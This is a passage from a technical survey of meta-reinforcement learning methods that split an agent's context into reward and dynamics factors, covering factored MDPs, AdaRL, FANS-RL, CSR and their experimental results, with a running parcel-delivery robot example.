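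Even a perfect prediction of the context can be of little use. Feng and colleagues narrowed the range of wind speeds from 0–10 to 4.8–5.2. The runner then moved almost the same way at every wind speed, so the context was hard to infer, and even a planner given the true wind speed gained almost nothing from it.

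## Splitting the context into reward factors and dynamics factors

VariBAD, LILAC and most related methods use a single vector $z$ to represent everything that can change. If the parcel robot did this, a new destination and a wet floor would both shift $z$, and the robot could not tell from the shift which parts of its knowledge still hold. Factorised methods split the context into parts, but papers use words like "factored" and "disentangled" for three different separations, and a method can make one without the others.

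### Three kinds of separation

The mildest separation is between the context and the state. LILAC gives its policy the current state and $z$ as separate inputs, so that what the agent learns in one context can carry over to another. *METTA* (2026) reports a direct test of this separation. Its method summarises past experience in a memory and also passes the current state to the policy and value networks. When the researchers removed this extra input, the memory had to represent both the state and the task. Performance in training hardly changed, but success on new tasks fell. The drop was largest in PointMaze, a navigation task. In the robot-arm benchmarks, it was larger in ML10, which has 10 training tasks, than in ML45, which has 45.

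The context can be split further into reward factors and dynamics factors. Suppose the parcel robot's building gets a third room, C, and its floor can be dry, damp, wet or icy. The goal is the reward factor and the floor condition is the dynamics factor. Three goals and four floor conditions make 12 combinations, but the robot has only 7 factor values to learn. Estimating the risk of a fall to within 5 percentage points takes about 100 crossings, so the robot would need 1,200 crossings if it treated the combinations as unrelated, but only 400 if it models the risk as depending on the floor and not the goal. It can then also plan a delivery to C over damp tiles without having met that combination. The goal and the floor condition can also change according to separate rules.

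Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, make the same argument with three factors of ten values each, which have 1,000 combinations but only 30 values. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk in a given direction with one leg disabled. One model described the context with a single vector of eight numbers, and another used one vector of four numbers for the dynamics and a second for the reward. Both trained on 12 of the 28 combinations of seven directions and four legs, and they did equally well on five new combinations. The model with separate vectors did better only when the robot had to walk in an eighth direction, absent from training. Counting combinations therefore overstates the benefit, because a neural network with a single vector does not have to learn each combination from scratch.

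The finest separation gives each factor its own place in the context and uses a sparse graph to record which dimensions of the state it affects. Separating only reward from dynamics leaves the floor, the wear on the wheels and the weight of the parcel mixed together, because all three are dynamics factors. With the graph, the robot can identify that a new floor condition changes only its chance of staying upright, so it has to re-estimate only that chance.

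A method can also separate individual factors without a graph. In *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave a four-legged robot one context vector for the terrain and another for its own properties, such as payload and motor strength. To make each vector represent only its own factor, they changed one factor at a time between successive training tasks and updated only that factor's vector. This requires labels that identify which factor changed. On familiar stairs, the robot succeeded in 1,892 of 2,000 trials, against 1,905 with CAVIA, which adapts a single context vector by gradient descent. On unfamiliar terrain, it succeeded in 281 trials, against 149 with CAVIA. With unusually heavy loads and weak motor control, it succeeded in 602, against 500. As in Perez and colleagues' test, the separation helped only outside the range of the training data.

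### Factored MDPs and dynamic Bayesian networks

The graph comes from the factored MDP, a compact way to describe an MDP with very many states. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Boutilier and colleagues. A factored MDP describes the state with several variables $s_1, \dots, s_d$. The next value of each variable depends on only a few of the current ones, which are its parents, and on the action:

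$$p(s' \mid s,a)=\prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i\big(s'_i \mid \mathrm{pa}(s'_i),\,a\big)$$

A dynamic Bayesian network shows these dependencies as a graph. Each variable has one node for the current step and one for the next, and an arrow runs from each parent to the variable it affects.

Guestrin and colleagues give the example of an administrator who maintains a ring of computers. Each computer either works or has failed, and its next condition depends on its current condition and that of one neighbour. A working computer keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if its neighbour has failed. Without reboots, four such probabilities describe each computer's behaviour, so a ring of 20 computers needs at most 80 numbers. The same ring has about a million states, so a full table of transition probabilities would have about a trillion entries. The reward also splits into small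 parts, because the administrator is paid for each working computer.

Planning can still be hard when the model is compact. Failures spread around the ring, so the state of one computer can eventually depend on all the others. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) warns against assuming that factored dynamics and rewards lead to a value function with a similar structure. Solving the problem exactly can take time exponential in the size of its description. Guestrin and colleagues instead approximate the value function by a sum of functions that each involve only a few variables, which lets them handle problems with more than $10^{40}$ states.

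The same caution applies to a factorised context. The parcel robot's model may need only 7 factor values, but the value of taking the short route to A depends on the goal and the floor together. The policy therefore still needs both as inputs and has to learn how to act in every combination.

### AdaRL: factors that stay constant within a domain

*AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) added change factors to the factored MDP. The method learns from several domains, which are versions of one environment with different settings, such as cartpole with different strengths of gravity. A short vector $\theta_k$ describes how domain $k$ differs from the others. It has separate parts for the dynamics, the reward and the observations (for example, noise in the camera image). Each factor is constant within a domain. Everything else is the same in all domains, including the binary masks, whose zeros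 and ones record which arrows the graph contains.

AdaRL first collects data in the training domains, for instance with random actions, and fits one model to all of them. This yields the masks and a value of $\theta_k$ for every domain. The fit penalises arrows in the graph and differences between domains, because the method assumes that a new domain usually changes only a few mechanisms. AdaRL then trains a single policy that takes the relevant factors as inputs. In a new domain, it estimates $\theta$ from a small sample and uses the policy without further training.

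The cartpole tests show how much the masks contribute. Huang and colleagues tested six settings, changing gravity, the mass of the cart or both to values within or beyond the training range. With 50 samples from the new domain, AdaRL had a higher average score in every setting than PEARL, CAVIA and a fixed policy trained on all domains. Without masks, AdaRL scored between 12 and 19 per cent lower, and in four of the six settings it scored below PEARL or CAVIA. Most of AdaRL's lead therefore seems to come from the graph. Only the dynamics changed, so these tests do not assess the separation of reward from dynamics.

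AdaRL requires the domain of each transition to be identified. That suits a robot that moves between buildings, but not one on a floor that may get wet during a trip.

### The factored non-stationary MDP

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extended AdaRL to factors that change over time. They call their model the factored non-stationary MDP and their algorithm FANS-RL, which earned higher average returns than LILAC in simulated robot tasks. The model has one equation for each dimension $i$ of the state and one for the reward:

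$$s_{i,t} = f_i\big(c_i^{s\to s}\odot s_{t-1},\;\; c_i^{a\to s}\odot a_{t-1},\;\; c_i^{\theta\to s}\odot \theta^s_t,\;\; \epsilon_{i,t}\big)$$

$$r_t = h\big(c^{s\to r}\odot s_t,\;\; c^{a\to r}\odot a_t,\;\; \theta^r_t,\;\; \epsilon^r_t\big)$$

Here $\theta^s_t$ contains the dynamics factors and $\theta^r_t$ the reward factors. The vectors $c$ are the masks, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so a zero in a mask removes the corresponding input. Each $\epsilon$ is random noise. The functions $f_i$ and $h$ are fixed, so any change in the dynamics or rewards must come through the factors.

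The factors follow equations of their own:

$$\theta^s_{j,t} = g^s\big(c_j^{\theta^s\to\theta^s}\odot \theta^s_{t-1},\; \epsilon^{\theta^s}_t\big), \qquad \theta^r_{k,t} = g^r\big(c_k^{\theta^r\to\theta^r}\odot \theta^r_{t-1},\; \epsilon^{\theta^r}_t\big)$$

Each factor is thus a Markov process that depends only on earlier factors of its own kind. The dynamics factors can drift while the reward factors jump, but the model cannot represent a link between the two kinds, such as rain that both wets the floor and sends more parcels to B. The state and the action do not appear in these equations, so the model also excludes changes that the agent causes, such as wear.

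Suppose the parcel robot's state consists of its position, whether it is upright, and the colour of a corridor lamp that switches between red and green. The dynamics factors are the condition of the floor and the rhythm of the lamp, and the only reward factor is the goal. In the table, a 1 means that the variable in that row depends directly on the one in that column.

| | Position | Upright | Lamp colour | Action | Floor factor | Lamp factor | Goal factor |
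|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next upright | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Next lamp colour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The floor factor directly affects only whether the robot stays upright, but it influences the reward indirectly, since a fallen robot cannot hand over its parcel. The goal factor affects only the reward. By design, the model has no arrows from the goal to the state or from the floor or lamp factor to the reward, and it assumes that every reward factor affects the reward. FANS-RL has to learn the other entries from data.

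The masks stay fixed while the factors change. A factor can switch off an arrow by taking a value at which it has no effect, but it cannot add an arrow that is missing from the masks.

### Which factors the policy needs

Not every factor matters for choosing actions. AdaRL and FANS-RL keep only those with a path of arrows to a present or future reward:

$$\theta_j \in \theta^{\min} \iff \theta_j \to \dots \to r_{t+\tau} \;\text{ for some } \tau \ge 0$$

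The same rule selects the dimensions of the state, $s^{\min}$. Together, $s^{\min}$ and $\theta^{\min}$ form the compact representation.

In the parcel robot example, position, upright and the goal factor have arrows to the reward, and the floor factor has a path to it through upright. The lamp factor affects only the lamp's colour, which affects only its own later values, so neither has a path to the reward. The compact representation therefore consists of position, upright, floor and goal. If the lamp has two possible rhythms, dropping the lamp factor reduces the number of factor combinations from 24 to 12.

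Huang and colleagues prove that, if the independencies in the data match the graph exactly, the compact representation is sufficient for learning the best policy and every part of it is necessary. The representation never includes observation factors. For example, if the camera image becomes noisier, the agent needs to know this to interpret the image, but the best action in each true state stays the same.

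"Necessary" has a limited meaning here, because the graph records whether a factor affects the reward but not by how much. Suppose the robot's probability of getting across stayed between 0.8 and 0.95. The short route would always be best, because it beats the long route whenever that probability is above 0.729. The floor factor would still have a path to the reward, so the policy would receive it as an input even though it never changed the choice of route.

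A variable outside the compact representation can also be useful evidence about the factors. If the lamp turned red whenever the tiles were wet, its colour would still have no path to the reward, but a robot that didn't already know the condition of the floor should use the colour to infer it. FANS-RL allows this because the networks that infer the factors receive the full state, and only the policy receives the reduced one.

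### How FANS-RL learns

FANS-RL first collects trajectories and trains a model called FN-VAE on them. This is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and learns to reconstruct the data from them. It has four kinds of components:

- Two encoders, one for $\theta^s$ and one for $\theta^r$. Each is an LSTM that reads the states, actions and rewards so far and produces a Gaussian belief about its factors.
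- Two factor-dynamics networks, which predict the next values of $\theta^s$ and $\theta^r$ from the previous ones.
- Transition decoders, which use $\theta^s$ to reconstruct the current state from the previous state and action, and to predict the next state.
- Reward decoders, which use $\theta^r$ to reconstruct the current reward and to predict the next one.

Both encoders read the same data, so the separation must come from the decoders. Suppose the tiles get wet and the robot falls on the way to A. The transition decoder had given the fall a low probability, so training moves $\theta^s$ towards values that raise the predicted probability of falling. The reward decoder receives a state in which the robot is no longer upright and correctly predicts a reward of 0, so $\theta^r$ needs no correction. With a single vector, the correction for the fall would also have changed the input to the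 reward decoder.

This works well because the state shows whether the robot has fallen. Suppose the robot couldn't tell, and knew only that it had earned nothing. If goals A and B had equal prior probabilities, and so did dry and wet floors, the probability of a wet floor would be 92 per cent given goal A and 50 per cent given goal B. The beliefs about the floor and the goal would depend on each other, which two separate Gaussians cannot represent.

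Training maximises a weighted sum of five terms. Reconstruction and prediction count in its favour, and the other three are penalties:

| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.8 | Log-probability of the current state and reward |
| Prediction | 0.8 | Log-probability of the next state and reward |
| KL | 0.5 | Difference between the encoders' beliefs and the factor-dynamics networks' predictions |
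| Sparsity | 0.1 | Sum of the entries in the masks |
| Smoothness | 0.02 | Absolute change in the factors from one step to the next |

The KL term has the same role as in LILAC, with the factor-dynamics networks in place of LILAC's LSTM. The sparsity term is necessary because extra arrows do not make the reconstruction worse, so without it the model could connect everything and the compact representation would exclude nothing. The smoothness term keeps the model from treating a single unlucky fall as a new floor condition.

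Once this initial model is ready, FANS-RL freezes the masks and works out the compact representation. It then repeats the following cycle at every step:

1. The factor-dynamics networks predict the current factors from the previous ones, and the agent draws a value for each. At the start of an episode, they continue from the last values of the episode before.
2. The policy chooses an action based on $s^{\min}$ and $\theta^{\min}$.
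3. The agent stores the transition in its replay buffer, together with the factor values.
4. FN-VAE trains on a stored trajectory, with the masks still frozen.
5. Soft actor-critic updates the policy on a batch from the buffer.

The paper gives two different sources for the factor values in step 1, so anyone implementing the method should check which one they are using. The pseudocode takes the values only from the factor-dynamics networks, which predict each value from the previous one. The policy formula instead uses the encoders' belief, which is based on everything the agent has observed so far. The difference matters when a change is hard to predict. If the tiles get wet without warning, the prediction will still be "dry" after three falls, whereas the encoder can respond to the first fall.

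The stored factor values may also become outdated, because the networks that produced them continue to train and the same value may later represent a different floor condition. LILAC avoids this problem by inferring the context of each stored episode again with the current encoder.

For abrupt changes, FANS-RL needs a list of the times when they can happen. It updates the factors only at those times, omits the prediction term just before them, and applies the smoothness term to the values before and after each one. Feng and colleagues assume that abrupt changes occur either between episodes or at the same steps in every episode. The parcel robot's goal fits this assumption because it changes only between deliveries, but a pipe can burst during a trip, so the robot would also need a change-point detector.

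### What the data can reveal about the graph

The policy can rely on the compact representation only if the masks are right. Feng and colleagues prove two propositions about whether data can determine the masks. Both require the agent to observe all the state variables directly.

According to one proposition, if the agent can also observe the factors, the data determine every mask, including those that link the factors to their own earlier values. The proof relies on tests of conditional independence. For example, to test whether the lamp's colour affects the robot's balance, one compares steps with the same position, action and factors but different lamp colours. If falls are equally common under both colours, there is no arrow from colour to balance. Each arrow points forward in time, because a later variable cannot affect an earlier one.

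The other proposition covers the usual case, in which the factors are hidden. The data still determine the masks that link the states, actions and rewards. They also determine which dimensions of the state the dynamics factors affect, and whether the reward function changes. The proof uses the date in place of the hidden factors. Suppose the robot falls in 5 of 100 crossings one week and in 60 of 100 the next. With the same position and action, its chance of staying upright depends on the date, so some dynamics factor must affect whether it stays upright. If its movements from place to place follow the same pattern in both weeks, no factor affects its position. If an upright robot earns 1 at A's door in one week and nothing in the next, the reward function has changed. AdaRL's proof works the same way but uses the domain's index instead of the date.

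However, when the factors are hidden, the data do not determine how many there are or how they influence one another. Worn wheels might raise a robot's risk of falling as much as a wet floor does. From the falls alone, we could tell that something affects the robot's balance, but not whether there are one or two causes. Only the total risk matters for the next delivery, but the distinction matters for predicting later risk, because a wet floor dries and worn wheels stay worn.

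The propositions also depend on several assumptions, each of which can fail for a real robot:

- *Fixed graph.* No new arrows may appear. In Feng and colleagues' own example, a model of a running robot that learned its graph while gravity was changing will not cope well with changing wind.
- *No hidden confounders.* Apart from the factors, no hidden variable may influence two of the observed ones. If passers-by trigger the lamp and also bump into the robot, the lamp's colour will predict falls, and the learned graph may contain a false arrow from the lamp to the robot's balance.
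- *No instantaneous effects.* One state variable may not affect another within the same time step, so the agent must take measurements faster than the variables interact. If the robot recorded its state only once per trip, a fall and the place where it stopped would appear in the same record.
- *Faithfulness.* Every arrow must leave a trace in the data. If the wheels automatically gripped harder on wet tiles, so that the risk of a fall stayed at exactly 5 per cent, the floor's effect would be invisible. Feng and colleagues warn that relationships without any randomness can also violate this assumption.
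- *Factors that are smooth functions of time.* This assumption appears only in the proof for hidden factors. It conflicts with the algorithm's version for abrupt changes, because a jump from dry to wet is not smooth.

Even if all of these hold, the propositions concern what perfect independence tests could find with unlimited data. FN-VAE instead learns the masks by gradient descent with a sparsity penalty, and the paper does not prove that this leads to the true graph. The propositions also do not apply when the agent sees only camera images, because it then has to construct the state variables itself and may not find the right ones. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) addresses this earlier step by using images to learn state variables that the agent can control independently.

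The later proof by Feng and colleagues for Ada-Diffuser does not settle whether the factors are separate, because it allows any invertible relabelling of the whole context vector. Numbering the robot's 12 combinations of goal and floor from 1 to 12 would be one such relabelling, since each number corresponds to exactly one combination, but it would not represent the goal and the floor separately.

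A stronger result exists for a narrower class of problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, prove that an agent can recover each factor separately if the factors are constant within a task and the state changes according to

$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B a_{t-1} + C\theta^s + \epsilon_t$$

The effects of the state, the action and the factors must therefore be additive, and no two factors may have interchangeable effects. The floor's effect on the parcel robot is not additive, because the floor matters only while the robot is on the tiles. Yang and colleagues have no proof for nonlinear transitions, but in their experiments the estimated factors rose or fell steadily with the true ones.

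The CSR method also relaxes the assumption of a fixed graph. On a new task, it first adjusts only the factors to fit the data. If its prediction error remains high, it adds new state variables and learns how they connect to the old ones. In the video game CoinRun, a new background colour requires only a new factor value, but an enemy the agent has not encountered before requires new variables.

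## How well factorised methods work and when they fail

An agent that can recover the factors of its context does not necessarily earn more reward by doing so. The FANS-RL experiments test this most directly, because the method separates reward factors from dynamics factors and the experiments changed both. They date from 2022, so they compare FANS-RL with LILAC, VariBAD and other methods of that time, not with the later DynaMITE-RL or WISDOM.

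### FANS-RL against the methods of its time

Feng and colleagues ran each method ten times in every setting. The Half-Cheetah runner had to keep to a target speed while the wind or the target changed, or a random joint stopped working. The Minitaur robot's mass and target speed changed, and a Sawyer robot arm had to reach a target that moved between episodes. All methods learned their policies with soft actor-critic. The oracle received the true wind, mass or target.

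The table gives average final returns. The last column shows the share of the gap between plain soft actor-critic (SAC) and the oracle that FANS-RL closed.

| Robot and change | SAC | Best other method | FANS-RL | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner: wind, between episodes | −113.4 | −70.1 (LILAC) | −32.6 | −24.4 | 91% |
| Runner: wind, within episodes | −107.5 | −65.1 (VariBAD) | −54.0 | −48.2 | 90% |
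| Runner: wind, continuous | −112.0 | −58.4 (LILAC) | −24.8 | −12.3 | 87% |
| Runner: disabled joint | −30.5 | −17.3 (VariBAD) | −15.1 | −9.6 | 74% |
| Runner: target speed | −131.5 | −53.1 (TRIO) | −38.7 | −10.9 | 77% |
| Runner: wind and target speed | −105.3 | −38.6 (VariBAD) | −36.2 | −15.2 | 77% |
| Minitaur: mass, within episodes | −9.6 | 8.5 (LILAC) | 20.2 | 44.9 | 55% |
| Minitaur: mass, continuous | −6.1 | −5.5 (LILAC) | 6.3 | 31.3 | 33% |
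| Minitaur: mass and target speed | −8.7 | 21.5 (VariBAD) | 40.2 | 43.0 | 95% |

The runner is penalised mainly for the difference between its speed and the target speed, and each episode lasts 50 steps. When the wind changed between episodes, FANS-RL averaged a reward of about −0.65 per step, compared with −0.49 for the oracle and −2.27 for soft actor-critic. On the Sawyer arm, FANS-RL scored −9.7, and the next best method, TRIO, scored −28.1.

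FANS-RL had the highest average of any method except the oracle in all ten settings. Of its 36 leads over individual methods, 34 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The two exceptions were its leads over VariBAD, which scored −38.6, and LILAC, which scored −45.6, on the runner with changing wind and target speed. On the runner, its lead over the best other method was 37.5 when only the wind changed, 14.4 when only the target speed changed, and 2.4 when both did, although a method that separates reward from dynamics ought to gain most when both change. However, FANS-RL had a clear lead on Minitaur when both reward and dynamics changed, and its lead on the runner grew when both factors changed faster.

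FANS-RL was furthest from the oracle when Minitaur's mass changed continuously. The speed of change is unlikely to be the reason, since the mass took more than 12 episodes to complete a cycle. The wider range of masses may be part of the reason. In the two settings where only the mass changed, it varied between 0.25 and 1.75, and FANS-RL closed 33 and 55 per cent of the gap. When the target speed also changed, the mass stayed between 0.5 and 1.5.

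The tests with two changing factors have a flaw that limits what either result can show. In episode $i$, the runner's wind $f$ and target speed $v$ were

$$f = 10 + 10\sin(wi), \qquad v = 1.5 + 1.5\sin(wi)$$

The same sine wave drives the wind and the target speed, so the wind is always 6.67 times the target speed. Minitaur's target speed is likewise always 0.4 times its mass, minus 0.1. This is like the parcel robot's floor being wet on exactly the days when parcels go to B. The robot would then have to learn two contexts instead of four, and a single number would describe them. An agent with an undivided vector could use the wet floor as evidence about the goal. These experiments therefore don't test whether a method can handle new combinations of familiar factors, which is the main reason for separating the factors.

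### Which parts of FANS-RL matter

Feng and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The factored representation, meaning the masks, contributed most, followed by predicting the next state. Predicting the next reward mattered when the reward function changed, and the smoothness penalty mattered for changes within an episode.

Another version used a single encoder that produced one mixed vector for both kinds of factor, and its returns were lower when rewards and dynamics both changed. Separate encoders therefore helped somewhat, even though one number would have described both changes. The masks helped more, as they apparently did in AdaRL's cartpole tests, and someone building an agent could use them without separating reward from dynamics.

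The team also checked whether the learned reward factors corresponded to the true target speed. For five episodes with targets between 0.04 and 2.85, the factor values were further apart the more the targets differed. Episodes with targets near 1.67 had almost identical factor values, even though some were as many as 377 episodes apart. FANS-RL had evidently learned to represent a recurring target in nearly the same way each time. A stricter test would have held the target fixed, changed the wind and checked that the reward factors did not change.

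### When FANS-RL fails

#### Changes at unlisted times

FANS-RL needs a list of possible change times to handle abrupt changes, and that list may be wrong. Suppose the list allows the floor to change only overnight, but a pipe bursts just before the first of the day's 20 deliveries. The floor factor stays at "dry" until the next morning, so the robot keeps taking the short route, which is worth 0.324 on wet tiles, instead of the long one, which is worth 0.590. It loses about 5.3 over the day.

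In the runner's within-episode test, the wind changed every ten steps and FANS-RL used the list to determine when to update. VariBAD has no such input, so the extra information may explain part of FANS-RL's lead of 11.1.

#### New kinds of change

FANS-RL freezes its masks after the initial phase, so it cannot adapt fully to a new kind of change. Suppose the parcel robot learned its masks during a month when only the floor changed. The only arrow from a dynamics factor to its movements then leads to "upright". If someone later installs a door that lets in gusts of wind, the model needs an arrow from a factor to the robot's position, but the mask for that arrow is zero. The rest of the model continues to train, so it can learn the average effect of the gusts, but it cannot distinguish a windy day from a calm one.

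To prevent this, the initial data would have to contain every kind of change the agent will meet. That requires predicting the changes and collecting a lot of data. In the runner's test with two changing factors, the initial phase used 100 trajectories, five times as many as when only the wind changed between episodes.

#### Large problems

Feng and colleagues say the computation needed to learn the graph is the main limit on how well the method scales. If the numbers of state variables, actions and factors all double, the number of possible arrows in the graph roughly quadruples. They hope to reduce this computation by learning graphs that carry over between tasks.

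#### Camera images

FANS-RL may perform well with camera images even though the proof that data determine the masks does not cover them. When the Sawyer arm had to insert a peg using only camera images, FANS-RL's best average return was 18.0, compared with 12.5 for ZeUS, a method with one shared context vector. The ZeUS figure comes from an earlier paper. High returns therefore do not prove that an agent has found the true graph, and an engineer who wants to use the graph to explain a failure has to check it separately.

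#### Actions that hardly vary

Data can reveal the effect of an action only if the agent sometimes acts differently in the same state. Suppose the parcel robot is a distance $s$ from the centre of the corridor and steers by an amount $a$, so that its next distance is

$$s' = ks + ga$$

where $g$ measures how well its wheels grip. If the robot always steers by $a=-s$, then $s'=(k-g)s$, and its records reveal only the difference $k-g$. If the distance halves at every step, the values $k=1$ and $g=0.5$ fit perfectly, and so do $k=0.8$ and $g=0.3$. The two models disagree as soon as the robot steers twice as hard. The first predicts that it will return exactly to the centre, and the second that a fifth of the distance will remain.

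Small random variations in steering would help identify the dynamics, but more data of the same kind would not. Soft actor-critic's entropy bonus supplies some of this variation, which also helps the agent find better actions. An agent that learns from the logs of a fixed controller may have no such variation in its data.

### Combining familiar factors in new ways

*Zero-Shot Policy Transfer with Disentangled Task Representation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) varies the goal and the physics independently, which avoids the flaw in FANS-RL's tests. In one task, a simulated runner had 20 target speeds and 20 sets of physical properties, such as mass and friction, making 400 combinations. The agent trained on about half of them and was tested on the rest. The other tasks used a four-legged robot with 15 goals and 15 sets of properties, and a robot arm that had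 to push a peg into a tilted hole with a clearance of half a millimetre.

The method modifies PEARL by replacing its single encoder with two, one for the goal and one for the physics, and joining their outputs to form the context. During training, each task is labelled with its goal and its set of properties. For each label, the method stores a running average of the corresponding encoder's output and penalises outputs that stray from it. To act in a new combination of goal and physics, it joins the two stored averages. The parcel robot could join the averages for "room C" and "damp" in the same way.

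In simulation, this method clearly outperformed two alternatives that also had no experience of the new task: soft actor-critic trained on all the training tasks, and PEARL with an uninformed context. It also outperformed PEARL after PEARL had collected eight trajectories in the new task. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the stored averages combine evidence from many training tasks, while a few trajectories from one task can be misleading.

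However, in this comparison the factorised method has labels that PEARL lacks. In another test, both methods had to infer the context from two trajectories of the new task, and their returns were about equal. Separate encoders were useful because someone could tell the agent which known goal and which known physics to combine, but they did not make inference more accurate in that test.

The amount of training data the method needs depends on how often each label appears. When Wu and colleagues reduced the training set to a tenth of the combinations, each speed and each set of properties appeared only about twice. Performance fell but remained well above that of PEARL with an uninformed context.

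Wu and colleagues also transferred the peg task from simulation to a real robot arm. Because the real arm's physics had no label, the agent first collected experience with the hole tilted in one direction. It then combined the physics part of the resulting context with the goals it had learned in simulation. It succeeded in 73.3 per cent of trials with the hole tilted in the other three directions, which is strong evidence that the physics estimate carried over to other goals. The method assumes that the factors are independent, which they list as a limitation.

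#### Using words as labels

Labels may come from ordinary task descriptions. *Modeling Unseen Environments with Language-Guided Composable Causal Components in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Huang, 2025) introduces WM3C, a world model with one group of hidden state variables for the verb in the description and another for the object. For example, the agent practises "pick-place ball" and "pull puck", and later receives the task "pick-place puck". This division differs from the one between reward and dynamics because a new verb can change both what the robot must achieve and how the scene moves.

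Wang and Huang prove that the data can separate these groups if each word varies enough. For example, a group of three variables needs at least four different words. In a synthetic test with three known groups, each learned group explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the matching true group and about 10 per cent of the variation in the others.

They then trained WM3C on 18 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and gave it 250,000 steps to adapt to each of nine new ones, with three random seeds. Seven of the new tasks recombined familiar verbs and objects. WM3C generally reached higher success rates on these than DreamerV3, a standard world-model agent, even though DreamerV3 could adjust all its weights and WM3C only some. The other two tasks each included a new verb or a new object, and the results were mixed.

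Even when the verb and object were both familiar, however, WM3C had to relearn how they interact. Wang and Huang point out that "open" requires a different movement for a door than for a window. The parcel robot would have the same difficulty if deliveries to C led down a ramp. It might know the way to C and how slippery damp tiles are on level ground, but not how slippery they are on a slope.

### When new variables appear

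Some changes introduce something wholly new, rather than a new combination of known parts. CSR addresses these by adding state variables when its old ones no longer explain the data. Yang and colleagues tested it on a sequence of cartpole tasks, using camera images. CSR, AdaRL and Dreamer all reached the maximum score of 500 in the original task. The table shows their scores in the three later tasks, averaged over five runs.

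| Change | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Steps CSR needed to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cart mass and gravity | 397.6 | 468.0 | 500.0 | 2,000 |
| Friction appears on the track | 311.6 | 410.0 | 500.0 | 4,000 |
| More forces to choose from | 356.3 | 407.5 | 500.0 | 10,000 |

AdaRL can adjust its change factors but cannot add variables. It scored 32 points below CSR when only mass and gravity differed, and 90 points below when friction appeared, as one would expect if a fixed set of variables hurts performance. The friction was easy to notice, though, because coloured segments of the track showed where it changed. Friction with no visible sign would have been a harder test.

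Results from five Atari video games are less favourable to factorising in general. The agents played four versions of each game in sequence, with different rules or difficulty. CSR had the highest average score in every game, and its scores were lower without the masks. But AdaRL, which also has masks and change factors, scored below Dreamer, which has neither, in four of the five games. In Crazy Climber, AdaRL averaged 62,565 points, Dreamer 68,027 and CSR 88,307. The differences between AdaRL and Dreamer in those four games were small relative to the variation between runs, so the structure made little difference for AdaRL.

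If CSR's prediction error exceeds its error from the first task, it searches for the best number of variables to add. Yang and colleagues found that this search improved performance but was slow because it requires training models of several sizes. Like AdaRL, CSR is unsuitable when conditions change during a trip, such as when a floor gets wet.

### Where an undivided vector does as well

An agent gains little from separating the factors when they have few combinations. At 100 crossings per estimate, as before, a robot with two rooms and two floor conditions would need 400 crossings if it treated all four contexts as unrelated, and 200 if it knew that the risk of a fall depended only on the floor. At 100 crossings a day, the difference is two days. With three rooms and four floor conditions, it is eight days, and it grows with every new room. Tests by Perez and colleagues suggest that this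 calculation overstates the advantage for neural networks.

Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, show that an undivided context vector can become partly factorised without being explicitly trained to. Their agents learned from recorded data and had a single encoder. In one environment, the researchers varied a simulated runner's target speed, which affected the reward, and its torso length, which affected the dynamics. They measured how closely each number in the context vector corresponded to one of these factors.

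The training objective made a large difference. Some versions predicted only the next state and reward. Others predicted several steps ahead, using a compressed description of the state that they learned at the same time:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\Big(\|\hat{x}_{t+h+1}-x_{t+h+1}\|^2+(\hat{r}_{t+h}-r_{t+h})^2\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the compressed state, $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{r}$ are the predictions, and $H$ is the number of steps. Each prediction builds on the previous one, so a mistake about the torso length affects all later predictions. This objective separated the two factors better than one-step prediction did, and better than multi-step prediction of the uncompressed state. An additional objective pushed the contexts of different tasks apart, which made the tasks easier to distinguish. In experiments with six random seeds, agents using both objectives also performed better on new tasks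 drawn from the same range as the training tasks.

The study shows that someone whose undivided context vector works badly should try a better training objective before redesigning the context. It tested no method with separate encoders, so it does not show that they are unnecessary.

Nakhaei and colleagues also ask where the remaining error comes from. They prove that the error in an agent's value estimates is at most

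$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P$$

where $\epsilon^R$ and $\epsilon^P$ are the largest errors in the predicted rewards and transition probabilities, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With a discount of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the bound multiplies reward errors by 10 and transition errors by 90. This is very cautious. If the parcel robot put the probability of a safe crossing at 0.90 instead of 0.95, $\epsilon^P$ would be 0.1 and the bound would be 9, but the value of the short route would be wrong by only 0.04.

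The breakdown of the errors is more informative than the size of the bound. Each $\epsilon$ is the sum of three parts: the error from compressing the state, the error the world model would have if the agent knew the true task, and the error from having to infer the task. When the researchers measured these parts for the transitions, the error from inferring the task was the largest in most experiments. A factorised context reduces this error only if it makes the factors easier to infer, and it cannot make up for missing evidence.

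How an agent collects and stores its evidence can matter more than how it divides the context. The agent in *METTA* has one undivided context vector, computed from summaries of earlier episodes and a memory network that continues to learn during each episode. On kinds of Meta-World environments absent from its training, the agent succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time, up to about 40 percentage points more often than its competitors. These included VariBAD and PEARL, whose context vectors are also undivided, so factorising cannot explain the improvement.

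A further experiment stopped the memory network from learning during episodes. Success fell sharply on unseen mazes, where the only reward was at a hidden goal. Performance hardly changed on ML10, where the agent could see the goal and only had to recognise the kind of task. In a pushing task with a hidden goal, the restricted agent did far worse than the full agent at first and had not caught up after 25 episodes in the same task. *METTA* leaves to future work the case where the goal moves during those episodes.

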